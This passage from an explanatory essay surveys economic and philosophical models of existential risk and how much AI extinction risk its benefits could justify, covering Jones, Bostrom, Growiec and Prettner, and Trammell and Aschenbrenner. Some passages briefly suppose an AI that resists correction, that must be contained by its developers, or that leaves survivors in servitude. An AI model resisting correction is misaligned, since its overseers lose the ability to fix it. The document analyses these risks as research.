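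With a risk of 20 per cent a century, the future is worth 0.8/0.2, or four centuries. If people removed all of this century's risk but none of the later risk, it would be worth 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …, or five centuries, a gain of one. With a risk of 0.1 per cent a century, removing this century's risk would raise the value from 999 centuries to 1,000, also a gain of one. A higher risk makes protection more likely to save humanity this century, but it also shortens the future that would be saved, and these effects cancel exactly.

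In this model, lowering this century's risk from 20 to 19 per cent is worth as much as five years of the present century. More generous assumptions raise the value of reducing risk less than one might expect. If the Nth century from now is N² times as valuable as this one, lowering this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century. If every century is equally valuable but people could lower the risk from 20 to 18 per cent in all of them, the gain is only five-ninths of a century's value.

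The stakes are very large only if existential risk is high now and soon falls. The table shows Thorstad's calculations of the value of cutting this century's risk from 20 to 18 per cent, measured in multiples of the value of a century like the present one.

| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1% a century | Later risk 0.1% | Later risk 0.01% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2 centuries | 1.6 | 16 | 160 |
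| 10 centuries | 0.4 | 2.8 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Ord and Aschenbrenner expect the risk to fall, while Thorstad finds their reasons weak. But the distant future can still matter even if people aren't confident that the risk will fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead's view that it would be overconfident to give humanity either a very high or very low chance of surviving for a billion years.

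Suppose there is a 99 per cent chance that the risk stays at 20 per cent a century, and a 1 per cent chance that it drops to 0.001 per cent after this century. In the first case, removing this century's risk adds one century to humanity's expected future. In the second, it gives humanity an extra 20 per cent chance of a future worth 100,000 centuries, a gain of 20,000 centuries. The expected gain across both cases is about 200 centuries. Thorstad is right that a high risk today is not enough to make the stakes enormous, but someone would have to be very sure that the danger will last before using his model to dismiss the stakes.

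### Weitzman's dismal theorem

Almost all of that average comes from a possibility with a 1 per cent chance. The economist Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) describes a case in which even less likely outcomes can dominate a decision. Weitzman gave what he called extremely crude estimates of a 5 per cent chance that the world would eventually warm by more than 10°C and a 1 per cent chance that it would warm by more than 20°C. Nobody has experienced such a world, so nobody can say with confidence how bad it would be.

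Weitzman's "dismal theorem" combines two assumptions. The first is that people have to learn from limited data how widely outcomes vary, so they cannot rule out a much wider spread than they have seen. As a result, the probability of an extreme loss falls only slowly as the loss grows. The second is that an extra unit of consumption becomes more valuable without limit as consumption approaches zero. Weitzman proved that, under these assumptions, the expected value of a guaranteed extra unit of future consumption is infinite. Taken literally, this means society should make almost any sacrifice to secure that unit.

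Weitzman did not recommend that. He avoided the infinity by setting a minimum level of consumption, below which civilisation counts as dead. He based this minimum on how much people would pay to reduce the risk of reaching it. But the result depends heavily on the minimum, and nobody knows whether it should be 1 per cent of present consumption, 0.1 per cent or something else. He concluded that economists who leave the most extreme outcomes out of their calculations may be ignoring the most important part.

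Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, replied that the theorem needs very strong assumptions, such as that zero consumption is infinitely bad. That would imply that society should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000. Nordhaus thinks people would sensibly tolerate a tiny chance of ruin if preventing it were prohibitively expensive.

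Nordhaus also argued that slowly falling probabilities do not always produce an infinite result. Suppose each further tenfold fall in consumption is 10,000 times less likely than the last. If η is 2, an extra pound becomes 100 times as valuable at each step, so each step adds a hundredth as much as the one before and the total is finite. If η is 5, the pound becomes 100,000 times as valuable, so each step adds ten times as much as the one before and the total has no limit. In this example the total becomes infinite once η reaches 4, which Nordhaus considers higher than people's choices normally imply.

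Nordhaus examined declines in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007 to estimate how quickly probabilities fall as losses get larger, and found that they fall too fast for Weitzman's theorem to apply. This evidence is weak for global catastrophes, because each of those countries could still trade with the rest of the world and receive aid from it. His objection to infinite losses is stronger, but it leaves Weitzman's practical warning largely intact, and Nordhaus accepts that extreme events sometimes matter enormously.

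### Tiny chances of vast outcomes

A finite loss can cause similar trouble if it is large enough. Alexander imagines a 1 in 100 billion chance that the first vaccination would create a pathogen that killed everyone. If humanity's future is ten billion people on Earth for a billion years, the expected loss is 100 million years of life, far less than vaccination has saved. If the future is 10^23 people around other stars for the same period, the expected loss is 10^21 years of life, or more than 100 billion years for each person now alive. In that case, someone maximising expected value would have refused the vaccine, unless vaccination also made extinction less likely in other ways.

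Philosophers use "fanaticism" to mean the willingness to let tiny chances of vast outcomes decide everything. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell, 2021) defines it as the view that for every good outcome, some tiny chance of an enormous good is better, and likewise for bad outcomes. Many people see fanaticism as a reason to reject expected value as a guide. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that every alternative also has drawbacks.

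They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999. He then offers 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and keeps multiplying the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Each exchange looks good, but after 50,000 of them the ticket gives 10^50,000 years with a probability below 1 in 10^21, and its owner will almost certainly die that night.

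There are only three ways to respond:

- **Accept all the exchanges.** Beckstead and Thomas call this reckless, because it gives up a certain good, however great, for an almost impossible one.
- **Refuse one of them.** They call this timid, because at some point even an unlimited increase in the prize cannot make up for a tiny drop in its probability.
- **Deny that "better than" carries over.** Each ticket can then be better than the one before without the last being better than the first. Someone with such preferences might pay for one exchange after another and end up where they began.

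A natural way to be timid is to put an upper limit on how much value the world can contain. But if happy civilisations in distant galaxies had already brought the world close to that limit, relieving the poverty of hundreds of millions of people here would add almost no value. It is hard to see why events in galaxies that nobody can reach should matter so much to how much we value relieving poverty here.

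Ignoring all probabilities below some threshold doesn't work well either, because the result depends on how finely outcomes are divided. Ten happy years could count as one outcome with a probability of a half, or as millions of slightly different outcomes that each fall below the threshold. Beckstead and Thomas avoid this problem by ignoring only the unusually good and bad ends of the range of outcomes, but they think the resulting view is an especially implausible form of timidity.

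The paradox casts doubt on the view that the first vaccination should have been stopped to protect humanity's distant future from a tiny risk. It matters less for technologies that may be seriously dangerous. In the forecasting tournament, even the superforecasters gave a median 1 per cent chance of human extinction by 2100, which few people would consider negligible. According to a forum summary of her paper, the philosopher Petra Kosonen argues that people can ignore very small probabilities and still have reason to care about the far future.

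### If the future might be bad

All these calculations assume that humanity's future would be good on balance. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, considers a billion-year future in which ten billion people live in misery, perhaps enslaved by a small group. He assumes this would be as bad as a happy future of the same size would be good. He assigns the happy future a probability of 1 in 100,000, the miserable one 1 in 10 million, and extinction within a century 1 in 100. Nearly all the remaining probability goes to a long but mediocre future or a short but happy one.

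Preventing extinction is clearly worthwhile by expected value, because the happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one. Lowering the probability of extinction by 1 in 100,000 adds about a billion very happy years of life. Pettigrew then applies a theory by the philosopher Lara Buchak that lets cautious people give extra weight to worse outcomes. It replaces the probability p of doing at least as well as a given outcome with R(p), for example p^1.5. Someone with this R would value an even chance of 100 units of some good or nothing as highly as about 35 units for certain.

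The weight of the happy future is 0.00001^1.5, or about 0.00000003. The weight of the miserable one is 1 − 0.9999999^1.5, or about 0.00000015, which is about five times as large. Preventing extinction makes both futures more likely, so this theory counts against preventing it. Pettigrew does not endorse hastening extinction. He notes that many people will see the result as a reason to reject one of its assumptions, and he remains agnostic about which conclusion to draw.

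The result depends heavily on his assumption that the happy future is very unlikely. If the happy future had a probability of 50 per cent and the miserable one 0.5 per cent, the ratio between the probabilities would be the same, but the happy future would have 47 times the weight of the miserable one. The same cautious person would then want to preserve humanity.

Pettigrew also argues that even people who are not cautious should be cautious when choosing for others. He imagines climbers roped together on a dangerous mountain, and says their leader should turn back if some would rather do so, even if most would go on. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, suggest a simpler explanation, which is that the leader should not expose people to serious harm without their consent. They add that today's choices affect who will exist and how cautious those people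 will be, so there may be no fixed set of attitudes to follow. *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* likewise argues that nobody has found a suitable way to combine people's attitudes to risk when different choices would create different populations.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's most practical reply is that people who fear a miserable future should try to prevent the misery, for example by working against permanent totalitarianism. However cautious one is, it is better to replace a given chance of a miserable future with the same chance of a good one than with the same chance of extinction. Attempts to bring about extinction could also involve wars or weapons that make a miserable future more likely. Pettigrew's argument likewise gives little support to reckless acceleration, because a technology that adds to the risk of extinction may also make a lasting tyranny easier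 to establish.

### The views that decide the verdict

Suppose a technology would permanently double everyone's wellbeing, and that rushing its development would bring it 20 years sooner but add one percentage point to the risk of extinction. The table compares the gain from rushing with the expected loss, both measured in years of the world's present wellbeing. The person-affecting row assumes that everyone alive has 40 years left.

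| View of the future | Gain from rushing | Expected loss | Better choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Person-affecting | 20 | 0.8 | Rush |
| Impersonal, discounted at 1% a year | 18 | 2 | Rush |
| Impersonal, discounted at 0.1% a year | 20 | 20 | About equal |
| Impersonal, 20% risk in every century | 16 | 10 | Rush |
| Impersonal, a secure billion years | 20 | 20 million | Wait |

For risks of about this size, the choice to accelerate technology depends mainly on whether possible future people count in full and whether humanity has a reasonable chance of reaching a long and safe future. Someone who accepts both, and expects that future to be good, should refuse to rush even if the added risk is one in a million, because the expected loss would still be 2,000 years of present wellbeing. If only people now alive count, an added risk of much more than one percentage point could be acceptable.

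## How large a risk of extinction the benefits could justify

Several researchers have tried to calculate how large a risk of extinction could be acceptable. Most study AI, because its developers promise faster growth and longer lives, while some of those developers warn that it could kill everyone. The answers range from about 0.001 per cent to 97 per cent, depending mostly on what the researchers assume about the value of wealth and longer life.

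### How long to run a dangerous technology

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines an AI that makes consumption per person grow at a rate g but has a probability δ of ending the world each year. Society has to choose T, the number of years to run it. To keep the model simple, Jones assumes that all the growth and all the danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount for ever. Expected wellbeing is proportional to

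e^(−δT) × u(c),

where e^(−δT) is the chance of survival, c is consumption after T years of growth, and u(c) is the wellbeing from a year of life at that level. Death counts as zero.

Running the AI slightly longer reduces the chance of survival at the rate δ. It raises wellbeing at the rate g × u′(c)c / u(c), where u′(c) is the wellbeing from one more unit of consumption. Society should stop when the two rates are equal, which happens when

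u(c) / (u′(c)c) = g / δ.

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. American government agencies value preventing a death at about $10 million. Jones spreads this over the 40 years a 40-year-old might have left, which gives $250,000 a year. Average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

Suppose the AI brings 10 per cent growth and a 1 per cent risk of extinction a year. The ratio of growth to risk is then 10, so the AI is worth using while a year of life is worth less than ten years of consumption. Today a year of life is worth six, so people should use the AI at first. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and a year of life is worth more, so they should stop when its value reaches ten years of consumption.

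How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Economists measure this with a coefficient of risk aversion, the η of the discounting formula. It is 1 for logarithmic utility, under which every doubling of consumption is equally valuable. The value of a year of life is then 6 + ln c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. That value reaches ten when ln c = 4, so people should use the AI until they are 55 times richer. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is 1 − e^−0.4, or about one third.

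With a coefficient of 2, wellbeing is 7 − 1/c and the value of a year of life is 7c − 1. That value reaches ten when consumption has risen by only 57 per cent, which takes 4.5 years and involves a total risk of extinction of 4 per cent.

At a risk of 2 per cent a year, the right side of the rule is 5. This is less than 6, so society should stop at once under either kind of utility. Jones calculated the table's results for 1 and 2 per cent, and the others follow from his rule.

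| Risk of extinction per year | Years of use, logarithmic utility | Total risk | Years of use, risk aversion of 2 | Total risk |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5% | 140 | 50% | 11 | 5% |
| 1% | 40 | 33% | 4.5 | 4% |
| 1.5% | 6.7 | 10% | 0.9 | 1% |
| 2% | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0% |

In Jones's model, people with logarithmic utility accept a larger total risk when AI is safer, because they use it for so much longer. Kelly's gambler also has logarithmic utility but would refuse any chance of losing everything. People in Jones's model accept some risk because he gives death a finite value.

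Jones says he made up the annual risks to illustrate the trade-off. The results are very sensitive to them. Under logarithmic utility, doubling the risk from 1 to 2 per cent changes the best choice from 40 years of use to none.

Whether to use the AI also depends on income. With a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American values a year of life at only 2.5 years of their own consumption. At a risk of 2 per cent a year, this person should use the AI for about five years and accept a total extinction risk of 10 per cent. The average American should refuse it, but would also die if the AI caused extinction. In *At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person.

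### Why endless wealth adds so little

In a second model, Jones treats the danger as a single risk that society takes when it adopts AI. If people survive, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent. He discounts the future by 1 per cent a year after allowing for births, and assumes that 1 per cent of people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years.

With a coefficient of 2, wellbeing can never exceed 7 a year, however rich people become. The value of the future is the value of living at that ceiling, minus the amount by which people fall short of it. Both shrink by 2 per cent a year through discounting and deaths, and the shortfall also shrinks as consumption grows:

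- Without AI, the future is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.04 = 325.
- With AI, it is worth 7/0.02 − 1/0.12 = 342.

Adopting AI is worthwhile if the chance of survival multiplied by 342 is more than 325, so the highest acceptable risk of extinction is 4.9 per cent. If AI made everyone infinitely rich at once, the future would be worth 350 and the limit would rise only to 7.1 per cent. The increase is small because utility is bounded in this case, and people who already have a wellbeing of 6 cannot gain much from wealth when the ceiling is 7.

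Logarithmic utility has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk of extinction short of certainty. Jones finds this implication unappealing and notes that many economists use risk-aversion coefficients above 1.

Longer lives would raise the limit much more than greater wealth would, because wealth can improve a year of life by only a sixth. If AI also halved the death rate, life expectancy would double to 200 years and the future would be worth 7/0.015 − 1/0.115 = 458. The limit would then be 1 − 325/458, or 29 per cent.

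| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the deaths | Infinite wealth | Infinite wealth and half the deaths |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds that people who care more about the future accept less risk if AI brings only wealth, but more if it also halves the death rate. When he lowers the discount rate by 1.45 percentage points, the limit for infinite wealth falls from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent at a coefficient of 2. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit instead rises from 30 to 91 per cent.

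This happens because Jones keeps the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. After allowing for births and deaths, the effective discount rate is 0.55 per cent a year without AI and 0.05 per cent with it. The future is worth about 1,230 without AI and 14,000 with it, so even a 10 per cent chance of the future with AI is better than the certainty of the one without it.

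The argument does not need endless population growth. Jones also imagines a world where the same number of people are born each year and nobody discounts the future. Doubling everyone's lifespan there would double the number of people alive at any time, so someone who wanted to maximize total wellbeing would accept a risk of extinction of up to 50 per cent to achieve it.

These results seem to contradict Bostrom's 2003 argument that a long future is a reason to put safety ahead of speed, but Jones assumes that society must adopt AI now or never, so refusing it means giving up longer lives in every later generation. If society could have the same benefits later at a lower risk, caring about the distant future would be a reason to wait. Jones accepts that it may be best to delay AI for as long as the risk can still be reduced.

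### Surgery rather than Russian roulette

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers whether and when to launch AI far more capable than people. He takes the person-affecting view, so only people now alive count. Bostrom thinks building such AI is more like risky surgery for a fatal disease than like Russian roulette, to which critics of AI have compared it. A patient with severe heart disease might die in surgery, but would also die without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now alive will eventually die too unless medicine improves greatly.

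Bostrom assumes that people have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent of people would die each year, which implies a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching it carries a probability x of killing everyone, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

or when x is below about 97 per cent. If it raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit would be 1 − 40/60, or 33 per cent.

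The 97 per cent limit also depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as a year now. Bostrom's later calculations include a discount rate of 3 per cent a year. At that rate, if death rates are constant, 40 years of remaining life are worth about 18 years today and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit falls to 44 per cent.

A patient might also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore lets the risk fall over time as researchers make AI safer. Without discounting, the best delay is

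t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

where p is the risk of launching now, r is the rate at which it falls, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, 1/40 and 1/1,400. If the result is negative, the best choice is to launch at once.

Suppose the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year. A year's delay reduces it to 47.5 per cent, which adds 2.5 percentage points to the chance of success. About 2.5 per cent of people die during that year, but half of them would have died in an immediate launch, so the loss from the delay is only about 1.25 points and waiting is worthwhile. After about nine years, the risk is 32 per cent, and the gain from another year no longer exceeds the loss. Waiting until then raises life expectancy from 700 years to about 774.

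The table applies Bostrom's formula to other rates of progress, with the same starting risk of 50 per cent.

| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 32% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 20% | 7.3 years | 10% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1% |

The best delay is short when progress in reducing the risk is very slow, because waiting achieves little, and when it is very fast, because the work is soon done. The best delay is longest when progress is moderate. If the starting risk is 20 per cent and falls by a twentieth a year, the best choice is to launch immediately.

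Bostrom then argues that safety research will progress fastest just after superintelligence is built. Before then, researchers can study only weaker systems. Afterwards, they can test the real one under controlled conditions and use it to help with the research, so he expects a burst of progress in the first weeks or months, followed by slower gains. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before releasing it widely.

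This conclusion assumes that developers can contain the finished system while they study it, and that they will stop when they are closest to success and pressure from competitors may be greatest. Bostrom acknowledges that nobody fully controls the timing and that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. He does not recommend a particular policy.

### Objections to Bostrom's calculation

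The most obvious objection is that Bostrom leaves out future people. In a note to an online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says he planned to analyse the impersonal view as well but put it off, perhaps for good. He has told critics that he does not endorse the person-affecting view as a complete guide, but thinks it worth examining because it could be part of a more plausible view. This is a reasonable defence of the calculation, but it means that anyone who gives future people much weight cannot use his limits as they stand.

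Another objection builds on a footnote in which Bostrom allows the risk to stand for the share of humanity expected to die. One critic imagines killing 97 per cent of people for certain so that the other 3 per cent can live for 1,400 years. Average life expectancy would be 0.03 × 1,400, or 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years expected without the killing. Under the simple model, the killing is therefore the better choice, although almost everyone would find it abhorrent.

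The critic argues that a 97 per cent chance of extinction is even worse than killing 97 per cent of people, because the 240 million or so survivors of the killing could rebuild, like the survivors in Parfit's example of a war that kills 99 per cent. Anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should therefore prefer the killing to the gamble, and so has a strong reason to reject the gamble too.

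Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when launching superintelligence would raise life expectancy, not whether the risk is acceptable. His later models add other considerations, such as the possibility that people value each extra year of a very long life less. He also argued that killing people at random may be morally different from letting technology progress, and that random killing would produce a very unequal outcome even if everyone had the same chance of surviving.

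The first reply is right about the simple model, but the critic pointed out that some of the later models still favour launching at a high risk, such as the 32 per cent above. The distinction between killing and letting technology progress does little to excuse the people who would launch the system, since they would be causing the deaths if it failed. Inequality is a real objection to saving only 3 per cent of people, but it is hard to see how killing the rest as well would be better.

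Jones's model has the same feature. He points out that it treats the death of 10 per cent of the population as equivalent to a 10 per cent chance of extinction, because each person has the same chance of dying in either case. Many people feel that extinction is worse, and he accepts that this could justify lower limits on acceptable risk.

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom considers people's wellbeing and mostly ignores their preferences. Häggström expects that most people would reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000. Bostrom himself notes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them, although the toss would leave their life expectancy unchanged. He allows for this reluctance in a later model, but only by treating extra years as worth progressively less, which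 cannot capture a wish for humanity to continue.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom says nothing about consent. He concedes that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but thinks developers should at least have the support of a solid majority of the world's population. The surgery analogy is weakest here, because a patient can refuse an operation, while nobody could opt out of a launch that might kill everyone.

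Häggström accuses Bostrom of making a bold case for haste while leaving himself room to say he was only exploring one moral view. Bostrom has conceded that people may quote him in this way. His disclaimers are clear, but the surgery analogy is much easier to remember.

The analogy also assumes that there is no other treatment. If ordinary medicine halved the death rate, it would make sense to wait longer for safer AI. In the example with a starting risk of 50 per cent and progress of 5 per cent a year, the best delay would rise from about nine years to 19, and the risk at launch would fall to 18 per cent. Bostrom agrees that better longevity medicine would justify a longer wait, but thinks such medicine has progressed slowly so far.

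### A limit below 1 per cent

Growiec and Prettner (2026) reach a far more cautious conclusion in *The Economics of p(doom)*, whose title uses a common shorthand for the probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. They assume that AI able to do all human work takes over important decisions and raises growth from 1.75 to 30 per cent a year, and calculate the largest risk that a planner acting for everyone should accept.

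The table gives their results at a discount rate of 3 per cent. The last column assumes that extinction is certain and shows how many years after the takeover it would have to happen for AI still to be worthwhile.

| Risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk of immediate extinction | Shortest acceptable time until certain extinction |
|---|---:|---:|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 45% | 42 years |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 196 years |
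| 2 | 0.001% | 379 years |

Growiec and Prettner prefer a coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic. They also argue that disaster may come long after a successful launch, because an AI with good aims could later misinterpret those aims or resist correction. They find that a planner with this coefficient should practically never build the AI if the risk of extinction rises steadily as AI makes people richer.

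Their limits are much lower than Jones's even where both use a coefficient of 2. This is partly because they leave out the benefit of longer lives, which they accept would favour AI. But Jones's limit is 4.9 per cent even without that benefit, so the omission cannot explain most of the difference.

The main explanation is the value placed on a year of life. Jones sets it at six years of consumption, to match the value American agencies use. Growiec and Prettner instead set wellbeing to zero at a minimum level of consumption. Their published limits imply that people today consume about 47,000 times that minimum. At a coefficient of 1.5, people already have 99.5 per cent of the greatest possible wellbeing, so even enormous growth can add almost nothing. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption, or about $17 million at Jones's figure of $40,000 a year.

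If a year of life is worth six years of consumption and the other assumptions stay the same, the limit rises from 0.28 per cent to about 16 per cent. At a coefficient of 2, it rises from 0.001 per cent to about 8 per cent. The very low limits are therefore weak evidence against taking a risk of 1 or 2 per cent, unless official figures greatly undervalue life.

Their findings about how much to pay for safety are more robust. Even with logarithmic utility, they calculate that people should give up 87.5 per cent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 per cent risk of immediate extinction. This would be possible because consumption growing at 30 per cent a year increases eightfold in about seven years, so giving up seven eighths of it would return people to the consumption level of seven years earlier. With Jones's value of life, the figure would still be about 80 per cent.

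### What to spend on reducing the risk

A risk below the limit may still be worth reducing. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that society will develop AI and asks how much to spend on making it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual US GDP per person.

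He compares this with the COVID-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 per cent of a year's output in response to a risk of death of roughly 0.3 per cent. The example shows that societies sometimes make large sacrifices to avoid risks of this size, though he does not claim that this was the right amount to give up.

How much society should spend on AI safety also depends on whether the spending works. In Jones's central case, AI has a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction after ten years, and safety work could remove at most half of that risk. Spending a year's output would achieve half of the possible reduction. The best policy in this case is to spend 15.8 per cent of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1 to 0.67 per cent.

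Because these figures are uncertain, Jones ran ten million simulations, varying the risk between 0 and 2 per cent, along with the value of life, the time available and the effectiveness of safety spending. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of output a year. It was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the simulations and zero in 33 per cent, mostly where the risk was very small or the spending would have achieved little.

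These figures exclude the value of future generations. Counting as many future people as are alive today nearly doubles spending in the central case, to 29.5 per cent of output. The case for spending on safety therefore depends much less on moral philosophy than the case for refusing AI does. It depends more on how much safety the money would buy, which the model cannot determine.

### The inputs that matter most

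Changing one input at a time in Jones's second model shows how much each matters. With a coefficient of 2 and 10 per cent growth, the limit is 4.9 per cent. If a successful launch also gave people Bostrom's 1,400 years of life, the limit would be about 50 per cent. If a year of life were instead worth 430 years of consumption, as in Growiec and Prettner's preferred case, the limit would be 0.08 per cent. Raising growth from 10 per cent to infinity changes the original 4.9 per cent limit by only about two percentage points.

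Whether the forecast risk of extinction from AI by 2100 is acceptable depends on the limit chosen. The superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent and the experts' 3 per cent are both above Growiec and Prettner's limit of 0.28 per cent and below Jones's 4.9 per cent. The worried group in the 2024 study gave a median of 20 per cent for an existential catastrophe. If the risk of extinction were that high, AI would be acceptable in Jones's model only if it also made lives much longer. Advocates who rely on economic growth alone therefore have a weaker case than those who can show that AI would prevent a large share of deaths.

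The models also simplify what failure would mean. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) objects that such work assumes AI with the wrong aims would harm people, without considering its incentives to help them. If only half of such failures caused extinction, a 10 per cent chance of failure would mean a 5 per cent chance of extinction. But survivors might live in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death. Models that compare only good lives with death omit this possibility.

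Perhaps the most important input is how much is lost by waiting. In Bostrom's model, the loss is mainly the 2.5 per cent of people who die each year. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) instead compares the risk of launching AI with the risk that another catastrophe will destroy humanity first. Binder was surprised how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and noted that selfish people should accept an even higher risk.

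In Bostrom's example, the risk of launching the technology starts at 50 per cent and falls by a twentieth each year. Someone who counts the ordinary deaths of people now alive should wait about nine years and accept a risk of 32 per cent. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival, and who puts the risk from other catastrophes at 0.1 per cent a year, should wait about 64 years and accept a risk of 2 per cent. The longer wait is worthwhile only if safety research keeps reducing the risk at the same rate for six decades and nobody else launches the technology in the meantime.

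## Whether slowing down is safer than continuing

The strongest safety case for acceleration starts from the risk that something else could destroy humanity while we wait for a safer version of a technology. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that people who care only about humanity's long-term survival should usually want technology to advance faster.

### State risk and transition risk

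Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on whether the danger is state risk or transition risk. State risk builds up with the time spent at a given level of technology. For example, once countries know how to make nuclear weapons, every further year brings another chance of nuclear war. Transition risk comes from developing or introducing a new technology, regardless of when that happens, such as switching on an AI whose effects nobody can predict. They used both examples in slides for a talk in January 2025.

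A society that passes through a dangerous state in half the time incurs half the state risk. But if switching on an AI carries a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe no matter which year it happens, doing it ten years earlier doesn't change the risk. *State vs step risk*, which calls transition risk "step risk", therefore concludes that there is a general reason to reduce state risks as soon as possible, but not step risks.

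### Moving quickly through danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model contains only state risk. The hazard rate δ depends on the level of technology, A, and society passes through every level in order. The risk from each level is its hazard rate multiplied by the time spent there, so cumulative risk is

H = ∫ δ(A) / (speed at A) dA.

Suppose the hazard is 0.1 per cent a year for the next century, 0.3 per cent a year for the following century, and zero after that. The cumulative hazard, H, is 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.4, and the chance of survival is e^−0.4, or 67 per cent. If technology advanced twice as fast, each period would last half as long at the same annual hazard, so H would be 0.2 and the chance of survival 82 per cent.

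Acceleration can still look like a mistake to people living through it. If this society leapt forward 50 years, it would reach the more dangerous level sooner, raising its chance of catastrophe in the next century from 10 to 18 per cent. But its chance of ever reaching safety would also rise, from 67 to 70 per cent, because it would skip 50 dangerous years. A commenter in the forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* noticed that faster growth also seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years in an earlier version of the model.

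In this model, people who care only about the near future have a reason to slow down, and those who care about the distant future have a reason to speed up. Bostrom reached the opposite conclusion in his argument about settling space because he assumed that delay would make the future safer.

If the hazard never falls far enough for H to be finite, catastrophe is certain eventually. A temporary acceleration can't make catastrophe more likely, but may bring it forward.

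### Why a permanent stop ends in catastrophe

If technology stopped advancing permanently, the hazard in this model would stay at its present level. At 0.1 per cent a year, humanity would have a 37 per cent chance of lasting 1,000 years and a 0.005 per cent chance of lasting 10,000. Any constant hazard above zero would eventually bring the chance of survival close to zero. Aschenbrenner concludes in *The Risks of Stagnation* that "it is stagnation that is risky".

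Returning to an earlier stage of development wouldn't help either. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its 1924 state. The yearly risk might be much lower than today's, but people would then have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again. If the world were set back like this enough times, one of the standoffs would presumably end in catastrophe.

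The continuing risk from existing technology is a good argument against stopping for ever, but a weak one against a pause. If the risk of catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year, a ten-year pause adds about a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe. The pause would be worthwhile if people used the time to reduce later risks by more than that. A society that stopped inventing could also lower its yearly risk by dismantling its nuclear weapons or controlling them better.

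### Why wealth might make the world safer

The model so far gives no reason to expect more advanced technology to be safe, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that without one, accelerating would rest on "blind hope". They therefore add a planner who decides how much consumption people should give up for safety, either by banning dangerous products or by paying for protection such as early pandemic detection.

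If A is the most that people could consume and x is the share they actually consume, the hazard rate is

δ = k × A^α × x^β,

where k sets the overall level of danger. In the main example, α is 1 and β is 2. If technology doubles and people keep consuming everything they can, both their consumption and the hazard double. If they instead keep consumption at its old level, x halves, which cuts the hazard to a quarter of what it would have been, and so to half of what it was before the doubling.

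A poor society has little reason to give up consumption for safety, because extra consumption is valuable and the future that safety would protect is poor too. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and the future is worth more. The hazard therefore rises and then falls. Economists call this shape a Kuznets curve, and some have found that pollution follows it as countries develop. Expecting faster growth also encourages caution now, because there will be a better future to lose.

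But the hazard falls fast enough for long-run survival only if the coefficient of risk aversion is above 1. The planner compares the benefit of 1 per cent more consumption with the extra danger it brings, which is proportional to the hazard rate times the value of the future. At a coefficient of 2, the benefit halves every time consumption doubles. Wellbeing also has a ceiling at this coefficient, so the value of the future stops growing. The hazard the planner accepts therefore halves too.

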